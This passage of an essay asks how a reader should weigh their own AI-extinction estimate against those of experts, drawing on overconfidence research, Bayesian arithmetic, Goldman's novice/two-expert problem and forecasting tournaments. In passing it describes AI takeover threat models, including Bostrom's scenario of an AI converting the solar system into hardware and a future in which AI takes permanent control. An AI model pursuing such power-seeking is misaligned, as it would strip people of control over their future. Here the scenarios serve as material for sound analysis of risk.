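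Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) explains that Light and colleagues tested people on uncontroversial facts, because the result would be circular if the test counted disagreement with the consensus as ignorance. The questions included whether antibiotics kill viruses and whether electrons are smaller than atoms. (One item may be less clear-cut. It counts as true that the oxygen we breathe comes from plants, but plankton produce a large share of it.) The researchers also let people bet on their answers. Strong opponents of the consensus were more willing to bet and lost money, so they were not just boasting.

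This result applies only loosely to the example reader, because AI risk, unlike vaccines, has no consensus to oppose, and a reader who puts the risk at 40% agrees with a good number of safety leaders. The result is also a correlation. Overconfidence may lead people to reject a consensus, or people who reject it for other reasons may come to feel well informed.

*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* finds that people with extreme attitudes to science, whether positive or negative, are confident that they understand it, even when they don't. The same may be true of strong opinions about AI, so a person who is certain that AI will be harmless has no more reason to trust their feeling of understanding than one who is certain of doom.

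Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* reports a finding that fits the example reader better. The computational social scientist Joana Gonçalves de Sá and her colleagues analysed four large surveys of scientific knowledge from Europe and the United States, conducted over 30 years. The most overconfident people had a fair amount of scientific knowledge and were also the most likely to follow popular science.

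### Which findings survive the criticism of Dunning–Kruger

People often call all of these results the Dunning–Kruger effect, but the name properly refers to a 1999 finding by Justin Kruger and Dunning that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. In a 2020 criticism summarised by Silicon Canals, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argue that two ordinary statistical facts can produce much of this pattern.

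One explanation for the Dunning–Kruger effect is that people tend to rate themselves above average. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they beat 65% of the others, whatever their score. The bottom quarter actually beat about 12% on average, so they overestimate themselves by 53 points. The top quarter beat about 88%, so they underestimate themselves by 23 points. A graph of these results would look like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though the worst performers had no less insight into their own ability than anyone else.

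The other is regression toward the mean. Some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day. If their self-estimates reflect how well they usually do, those estimates will look too high, and the self-estimates of people who got lucky will look too low.

The criticism applies to studies that sort people by test score and then compare the score with a self-rating. Sanchez and Dunning followed the same people as they learned, and Hong and colleagues assigned students to groups at random, so sorting by score cannot explain either result. Light and colleagues grouped people by their attitudes, and an unreliable test would have made the link between attitudes and knowledge harder to find, not created it. Aslett and colleagues measured whether people judged articles correctly, which does not require self-ratings.

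The beginner's bubble conflicts with the popular version of Dunning–Kruger, in which complete novices are the most overconfident. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Sanchez and Dunning proposed that people with no knowledge or experience avoid overconfidence but develop it after learning a little. *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review article, treats the two effects separately and notes that "beginner" can mean someone who knows nothing or someone with some experience. After 100 hours, the example reader has some experience, so the beginner's bubble is the more relevant finding.

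### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured how an evening event changed people's estimates of AI risk and their confidence in those estimates. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

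The survey used the 2023 question about extinction or similar disempowerment, but told people to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the change depended strongly on how much people said they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
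|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Confidence rose most among people who had known a little about the subject, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relation to how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, about an hour later, the less familiar people gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones.

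Kestin and Soares take the joint rise in estimates and confidence as evidence that people were updating their beliefs, which may be true. Experts had presumably heard the arguments before and had no reason to change their estimates, while newcomers heard something new. Sensible people listening to a good argument would produce this pattern, but so would people in a beginner's bubble of overconfidence or people with no defence against a skilled speaker. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth.

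The numbers are also small. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People rated their own prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed their idea of how much they had known. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the polling was anonymous.

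The audience heard some opposing arguments. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, including the idea that language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares suggest that such points may have meant more to the experts. Still, no second speaker made the opposing case, and Soares, who was the speaker, also co-wrote the paper, so he helped measure how persuasive he had been.

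### How much being persuaded is worth

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, describes a similar experience with books about ancient history in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose theory made him famous in the 1950s. As Ballantyne and colleagues explain, Velikovsky claimed that ancient myths record real disasters in which other planets nearly hit the Earth. Velikovsky convinced Alexander, then a rebuttal convinced him that Velikovsky was obviously wrong, then a reply to the rebuttal convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and so on. Reading other cranks finally stopped him from switching sides. Several were just as persuasive, and their theories contradicted one another, so at most one could be right.

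Alexander concluded that false arguments in this field sounded as good to him as true ones, so he should not treat an argument's persuasiveness as evidence and should keep his earlier beliefs. In psychology, learned helplessness occurs when an animal that could not escape a series of shocks stops trying to escape, even once it can. Alexander's version is deliberately refusing to be persuaded by arguments one can't answer. He thinks this is the right policy for most people in fields where they can't tell good arguments from bad, although he still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects.

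Suppose a skilled writer would persuade a reader 90% of the time when the writer's claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The reader gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, then reads the article and finds it persuasive. Out of 1,000 such claims, about 100 would be true, and the writer would persuade the reader of 90 of them. The other 900 would be false, and the writer would persuade the reader of 540. Of the 630 claims the reader would come to believe, 90 would be true, or about 14%.

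Being persuaded multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/60, or 1.5. This should move the person only from 10% to 14%, even if the article felt conclusive. The size of the change depends mostly on how often arguments for false claims succeed. If the writer could persuade this person of only 10% of false claims, being persuaded would multiply the odds by 9, and the person should end up at 50%. When Alexander read about ancient history, he was persuaded of true and false claims at about the same rate, so the odds stayed the same.

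Failing to be persuaded is evidence too. In the same example, the person would remain unpersuaded by 10 of the true claims and 360 of the false ones, so if the article doesn't persuade them, their estimate should drop from 10% to about 3%. Before they read it, there is a 63% chance that their estimate will rise to 14% and a 37% chance that it will fall to 3%, which averages out at 10%. Someone who expects an article to raise their estimate on average is therefore either planning to react to it wrongly or should already have a higher estimate.

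At Harvard, 40% of those who had known a little did not change their estimates, and none lowered them. This may mean that people who found the argument unconvincing didn't count it as evidence either way. The evidence for this is weak, because the bands were up to 20 points wide and would have hidden small drops. The whole audience also heard the same talk, and an unusually strong talk could justify everyone raising their estimates.

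To move from the panel's 5% to 40%, the example reader has to multiply the odds by nearly 13. If each persuasive article multiplies the odds by 1.5, six or seven articles would be enough. The reader can get through far more than that in a hundred hours, but the calculation is valid only if the articles are independent.

A second article from the same circle adds much less. Its author has probably read the first one, discussed it with the same friends, and borrowed its best examples. Suppose a reader persuaded by the first article would also find the second persuasive 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The second article then multiplies the odds by only 95/90, which raises the estimate from 14% to 15%. An equally persuasive article by someone who had reached the same conclusion independently would have raised it to 20%.

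Someone who applied Alexander's policy to everything could never learn from an argument. In 2015, a person who refused to be persuaded that AI would soon advance rapidly would have kept the common view that such advances were decades away, and would have been wrong. The policy also requires an earlier belief to fall back on. In ancient history, that can be the historians' consensus. On AI risk, experts would give a newcomer very different starting points, and the newcomer's own first guess has little to support it.

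Most people also judge some kinds of argument better than others. Anyone who can follow a short calculation will catch most false ones, so being persuaded by one is strong evidence that it is correct. An analogy between AI and the arrival of a more intelligent species is much harder to check, and probably persuades people almost as often when it is misleading as when it is sound. Readers could try to estimate how often each kind of argument misleads them by recalling arguments that once convinced them and later turned out to be wrong.

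### Which arguments get written

Even someone who reads articles from many different circles will not see a fair sample of informed opinion, because some conclusions give people much more reason to write than others. Imagine that 100 people each spend a year studying AI risk. Twenty conclude that the risk is large, and ten of them write about it because they think lives depend on it. The other 80 conclude that it is small, and only four of them write about it. Worried people would then have written 10 of the 14 articles, although they are only a fifth of those who studied the subject.

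Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, raised a version of this problem in the mid-2010s in articles for AI Impacts. She was discussing forecasts of when AI would match humans. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, she argued, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. Both effects make the forecasts that outsiders see too early on average. (Events since then suggest that many of the forecasts were, if anything, too late, which shows that a real selection effect can be smaller than other errors.)

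In a sceptical 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the same idea to arguments. He pointed out that worried people have put years of work into the case for AI risk, while far less effort has gone into the case against it. Readers therefore find more arguments for the risk than against it. The arguments for it are also unusually persuasive, whether or not they are true, because authors who explain the danger to hundreds of audiences learn which examples work and drop the rest. This practice raises the share of false claims that a writer could make convincing, which was 60% in the earlier calculation.

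Published sceptics are unrepresentative too. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and is unsure about it has little to write an essay about, and editors have little reason to want one. Those who do publish tend to find the idea ridiculous or think it distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Others work for companies that would lose money if governments took the risk seriously. Many published sceptics are replying to a particular worried author and can choose a weak claim to attack. A reader who alternates between the two literatures may therefore see the most confident writing from both extremes and hardly anything by the people in between.

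Much of the sceptical writing is also less polished, since fewer people have worked on it full time. A reader may find it unconvincing for that reason and conclude that the worried side has won the argument. Some of the most careful criticism comes from people who are worried themselves. Grace, for example, takes AI risk seriously, but in 2022 she published a long list of gaps in the standard case for it. Selection affects pieces like this less, because the author had no need to defend a side.

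Selection in what gets published matters for the looser judgements that readers make, such as that most serious writers seem worried, or that nobody has a good answer to some point. It doesn't affect whether a particular argument is sound. In mathematics, an argument that has gone unanswered for years is probably right, because experts would have gained by finding a mistake. But an AI researcher who thinks an argument for catastrophe is weak gains very little by spending a month explaining why. So if the example reader can't find a good reply to one of the arguments behind the 40%, part of the reason may be that hardly anyone has tried to write one.

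## Choosing between experts who disagree

People who are worried about AI risk write more about it than people who aren't, so a reader can't tell which experts are right from how much each side has written. Someone who can't settle the dispute from the arguments can still ask which experts are more likely to be right. The philosopher Goldman, whose definition of an expert appeared earlier, calls this the *novice/two-expert problem*. A novice, who has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them, hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The problem is whether the novice can have good reason to believe one over the other.

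When eyewitnesses disagree, a juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each one was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for comparable checks on people who claim specialist knowledge, partly in answer to the philosopher John Hardwig, who thought that a layperson's trust in experts is blind. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

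The example reader has some knowledge of the subject but is close to a novice on technical questions, such as whether present safety methods will keep working.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice who can check an argument's premises, and can see that they support the conclusion, may accept the conclusion. Usually, though, some of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can check them. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly cannot, the first probably knows the subject better. He warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

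On AI risk, judging experts by who wins a live debate favours whoever has had more practice. Someone who often speaks about the danger has heard nearly every objection, while a professor of machine learning who thinks the risk is small may be hearing some of the arguments for the first time. The professor could lose badly and still be right. Written exchanges are a fairer test, since both sides have time to think and a reader can list the objections that nobody answered.

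Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement from other experts, because universities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. Credentials are little help here, because Hinton and LeCun share a Turing Award and still disagree about existential risk from AI, and no university certifies anyone in estimating the chance of human extinction. They are still a reason to believe a machine learning researcher over a novelist about how AI models learn.

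To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who speaks against their own interest therefore deserves more attention, and employees of AI companies who warn about their employers' products, such as Evan Hubinger, seem to be doing that. But warning that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful, and a company that markets itself as careful may gain from alarm. Many sceptics work for companies that strict regulation would hurt. Goldman adds that a bias shared by an entire field is especially hard for a novice to detect, and AI researchers and safety researchers could each have one.

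### Whether to count experts

Goldman argues that additional experts who share a view may add nothing to its credibility, so a novice may not be able to rely on the majority even if most researchers say the risk is small. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement is no more evidence than the guru's own opinion. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

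His argument uses probabilities. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The first bracket is the factor by which X's opinion alone multiplies the odds, and the second is the further factor from Y's agreement. Suppose X believes 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, so that X's opinion multiplies the odds by 4. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the second bracket is 90/90 and Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y examines X's reasons and agrees with 90% of X's true beliefs but only 45% of the false ones, the second bracket is 90/45 and Y's agreement doubles the odds.

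Y can therefore learn everything from X and still add evidence, as long as Y would sometimes have caught X's mistakes. For the same reason, a small group can outweigh a larger one. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. He says that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and the rumour are unconvincing examples. A possible counterexample is a guru whose followers choose carefully and leave when the advice turns out badly. Each follower agrees with the guru about everything, but a large following is still evidence that the guru is reliable. Goldman could answer that these followers are not really blind, since they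 would be less likely to follow someone who was usually wrong. The question is then how well people choose whom to follow, which a novice may know very little about.

Coady thinks there is some truth behind Goldman's principle, and uses economists' work on *information cascades* to explain it. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. Once a few have chosen the same thing, it can be sensible for everyone else to copy them, whatever their own information suggests. A thousand matching choices may then reflect the information of only two or three people. Coady ends with a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold.

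For AI risk, Goldman's advice seems safer, because neither camp's opinions are clearly independent. Many worried people learned the case for concern from a handful of authors, and a researcher who has thought "very little" about the subject may be repeating what colleagues assume. A novice can look for people who reached their view independently. Hinton's opinion is therefore better evidence than that of a student who was already convinced when they joined a safety group.

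### Whether a novice can judge experts at all

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right ones and that people already use them. But he argues that they can't help a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust, because using them properly takes expertise the novice lacks.

Novices will find it hard to judge how much weight agreement among experts deserves. Scientists constantly depend on each other, as when a biologist relies on the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, and the healthy amount of dependence differs from field to field. Critics can always call a consensus groupthink, and a novice would have to know the field in detail to tell whether they are right.

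Track records have a similar problem when the two sides disagree about what counts as success. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, while other evidence suggests that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. If specialists can't agree on how a past recession affected deaths, which can be counted, a novice can hardly judge whose predictions were right.

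Levy compares a novice's choice between experts to epistemic trespassing. If a physicist is unreliable about vaccines, someone with no scientific training is unlikely to do better at choosing which vaccine researcher to believe. In his view, people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have. People who trust the well-known universities believe the researchers who work there, while people who distrust those universities believe others whose credentials seem just as good to them. Levy advises novices to "trust well", but admits this may not be very useful. He would rather change people's surroundings, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

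Goldman's account of track records contains the best reply. A claim that is esoteric now may be easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right has a reason to trust that person that doesn't depend on already trusting the right university. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were countless possible answers, as there were for the engineers planning the first Moon landing.

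Levy replies that when a record is that easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. This is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. It is less convincing for AI, because forecasters have made many predictions with specific dates since 2022, and the results have only recently started to come in. Levy also concedes that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, since the judge can start from whatever both sides accept. The example reader only needs to know whether one group deserves somewhat more weight, and doesn't have to declare a winner.

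Levy's pessimism about the other four sources looks right for AI risk. Both camps have impressive credentials, able debaters, plenty of supporters and something to gain. The advice to "trust well" is even harder to follow than usual, because there is no established mainstream to trust.

### When a good record misleads

Even a public track record may lead people to the wrong experts if they rely on it too early. Huang demonstrates this in *Track Records* with a computer simulation in which scientists try to find out how often a coin lands heads, with six possible answers from 0% to 100%. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once, revises their opinion and predicts the next toss. Some revise more carelessly than others, and everyone can see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. In one version the scientists ignore each other's opinions, while in the other they also move towards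 the opinions of the colleagues with the best records.

Listening to the best performers made the scientists less accurate on average, and those consulted most were much less reliably the most accurate. After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by luck, and others copy their mistakes. More tosses don't correct this, because by then everyone's opinions are so similar that their records barely differ. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who believes 70% and someone who believes 72% will score almost the same.

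Average accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, but only a little when half of them chose their advisers at random instead of by track record. Huang doubts that real scientists can often wait that long. She also describes a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn more slowly whom to trust and end up trusting the right people, so the result depends on how the model is set up.

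AI risk has the features that cause trouble in Huang's model. Few predictions can be checked yet, and one striking early success can attract a large following. A reader who now picks the expert with the most famous success may be picking the luckiest of several hundred. If so, the agreement of that expert's admirers would add no further evidence, for the reason Goldman gives.

### A tournament on existential risk

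A better record would include many people who answered the same questions at the same time, so that nobody could pick out only the successes afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the LEAP panel, began building one in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October. They worked through the questions in four stages, discussing their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons.

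The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts. They could not wait to check forecasts for dates after 2030, so they scored those using *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer they came. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI. A catastrophe here means that over 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

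| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI figures in the experts' column come from only about 30 AI specialists. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. These dangers have different causes, so the pattern may reflect a general view of how fragile civilisation is, as well as what people know about each risk.

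Hardly any participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they had looked for support for what they already believed, especially when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with the second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

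The disagreement may also have persisted for practical reasons. Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement said that teammates could take over a week to reply, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. One had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements and doubted that comment threads were adequate. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that written exchanges between busy strangers don't settle this dispute, but weaker evidence that nothing could settle it.

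The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. The same selection effect makes the safety leaders' estimates hard to interpret.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the lower estimates. Among the five AI specialists who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24% instead of 3%. This would be a reason to trust the sceptics if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events. However, the superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they predicted each other well, and Hadshar suggests that this may be because they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Knowing each other's views would not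 necessarily help them predict what AI will do.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions resolved by mid-2025. Apart from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

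On AI, however, the experts did clearly better. Both groups underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
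| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so most of that figure comes from counting the same evidence several times, and the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

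The experts may also have done well partly because they tend to expect progress in their own field. On climate technology, that tendency would have made their forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

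Neither group did especially well. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to people's estimates of existential risk, which is the result that matters most for the example reader. With only 38 questions, a modest link could exist without showing up. But anyone who follows the experts on extinction because they predicted AI test scores better is assuming that one skill carries over to the other, and so far the data show no sign that it does.

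The tournament offers better guidance on whether to follow a person or a group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. On these questions, that gain was more than five times the gain available from picking the best group instead of the worst. A reader who adopts one expert's estimate, whether Hinton's or LeCun's, gives up this advantage.

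On extinction from AI, though, the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, and nothing in the record justifies preferring either group. The midpoint between the medians on the log-odds scale is about 1.1%. That is a reasonable summary of what both groups thought in 2022, but they answered before ChatGPT was released, and the figure excludes catastrophes short of extinction.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

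LEAP's members made their first forecasts in 2025, when there was much more evidence of what AI could do, but many still expected too little. One question was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had a recognised solution at the time. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports an expert median of 60% for 2040.

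In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and noted that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and said that Claude often outpaced him. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

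Other forecasters predicted later dates. In late 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was September 2031 for the next solution to a Millennium problem and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

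The LEAP forecast for 2027 may nevertheless count as a success. Under the panel's rules, a problem is solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed this and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will probably get an excellent score on that question, even though AI has done what most people would take the question to be about. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided how to apply its prize rules, which its president says "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". A novice who looked only at the scores would get the wrong idea of who understood AI, a difficulty Levy would recognise.

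Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. His main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports suggested it was Navier–Stokes. Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, so a novice applying Goldman's test of interests would have discounted him. A rival company produced a solution to that problem about 20 months after his remark.

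A single surprise does not refute a forecast of 20%, because one in five such events should happen. It is more telling that forecasters have repeatedly erred in the same direction, in the 2022 tournament, in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and on LEAP. In spring 2026, LEAP's members also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for December. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

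Events seem to be bringing the two groups together faster than argument did. LEAP asked its members twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms leading professionals at desk work is now 2047, three years before the experts'. The superforecasters' reputation for expecting little from AI is based on their views from 2022.

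### Why faster progress need not mean a higher risk

The arrival of very capable AI is only the first step in the common account of an AI catastrophe, and test scores and mathematical proofs are mostly evidence about that step. People who underestimated AI progress therefore did not necessarily underestimate the danger.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy as profoundly, would exist by 2070. According to Hadshar, among those who answered this later survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of about nine to a factor of six. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen once such AI existed, which mathematics benchmarks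 don't test.

The timing could still affect the later steps, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, as LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed. But some tournament teams argued that AI systems would themselves help with safety research. The two sides also disagree about which effect is larger.

Some people see the Riemann proof as direct evidence of danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but alarming as a sign of what the process can do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* takes that possibility seriously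 but also considers that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the methods, his argument mainly shows that more powerful AI may come soon. It also needs the premise that people will fail to control that AI, and the proof provides little evidence about that. The same article describes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without doing anything like that. This is only slightly reassuring, because Bostrom was imagining a far more powerful machine.

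If someone has underestimated AI progress, how far they should raise their estimate of the risk depends on why that estimate was low. Suppose a sceptic put the risk this century at 0.5%, by giving powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. If recent events persuade them that its arrival is 80% likely, their estimate should rise eightfold, to 4%. Another sceptic may have already thought that its arrival was 80% likely, but that people would almost certainly keep it under control. Even if this person became certain that it would arrive, their estimate would rise by only a quarter.

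## Tests of whether one has read enough to disagree

An argument that persuades one sceptic about AI risk may be irrelevant to another whose estimate is low for a different reason. Before claiming that the experts are wrong, the example reader needs to find the *crux*, a point of disagreement that, if settled, would change someone's conclusion. When two people argue about whether to drive or take the train, punctuality is a crux if the one who wants to drive would take the train if it ran on time. The ticket price isn't a crux if neither would change their mind over it.

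The reader should be able to say which premise explains the gap between the panel's 5% and their own 40%. If they can't, the 40% may be little more than a general impression from reading a lot of alarming books.

The reader also needs to explain why experts would get that premise wrong, since they probably know more about it. "AI researchers are in denial" is a poor explanation, because a sceptic can just as easily say that safety researchers enjoy being alarmed. A better explanation is that the premise is outside the researchers' field, or that they answered before some important evidence came out.

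People are good at inventing such explanations after they have made up their minds, so it helps to ask what else would be true if the explanation were right. If researchers give low estimates because they have never met the arguments, those who know the arguments should be much more worried. Field found only a weak link between knowing them and being worried, so ignorance of the arguments probably explains only a small part of the gap.

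### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Hardly anyone changed their mind in the 2022 tournament, and the organisers later tried again with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

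In the tournament, all 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and questioned experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80, not much less than the example reader has spent reading.

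The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but most people survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this focus and thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. If the same ratio applies to the reader's 40%, only about 8 percentage points are for extinction, which is below the worried group's 20%.

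Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars asked said such a project had shifted their beliefs or their opponent's, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What would have changed their minds

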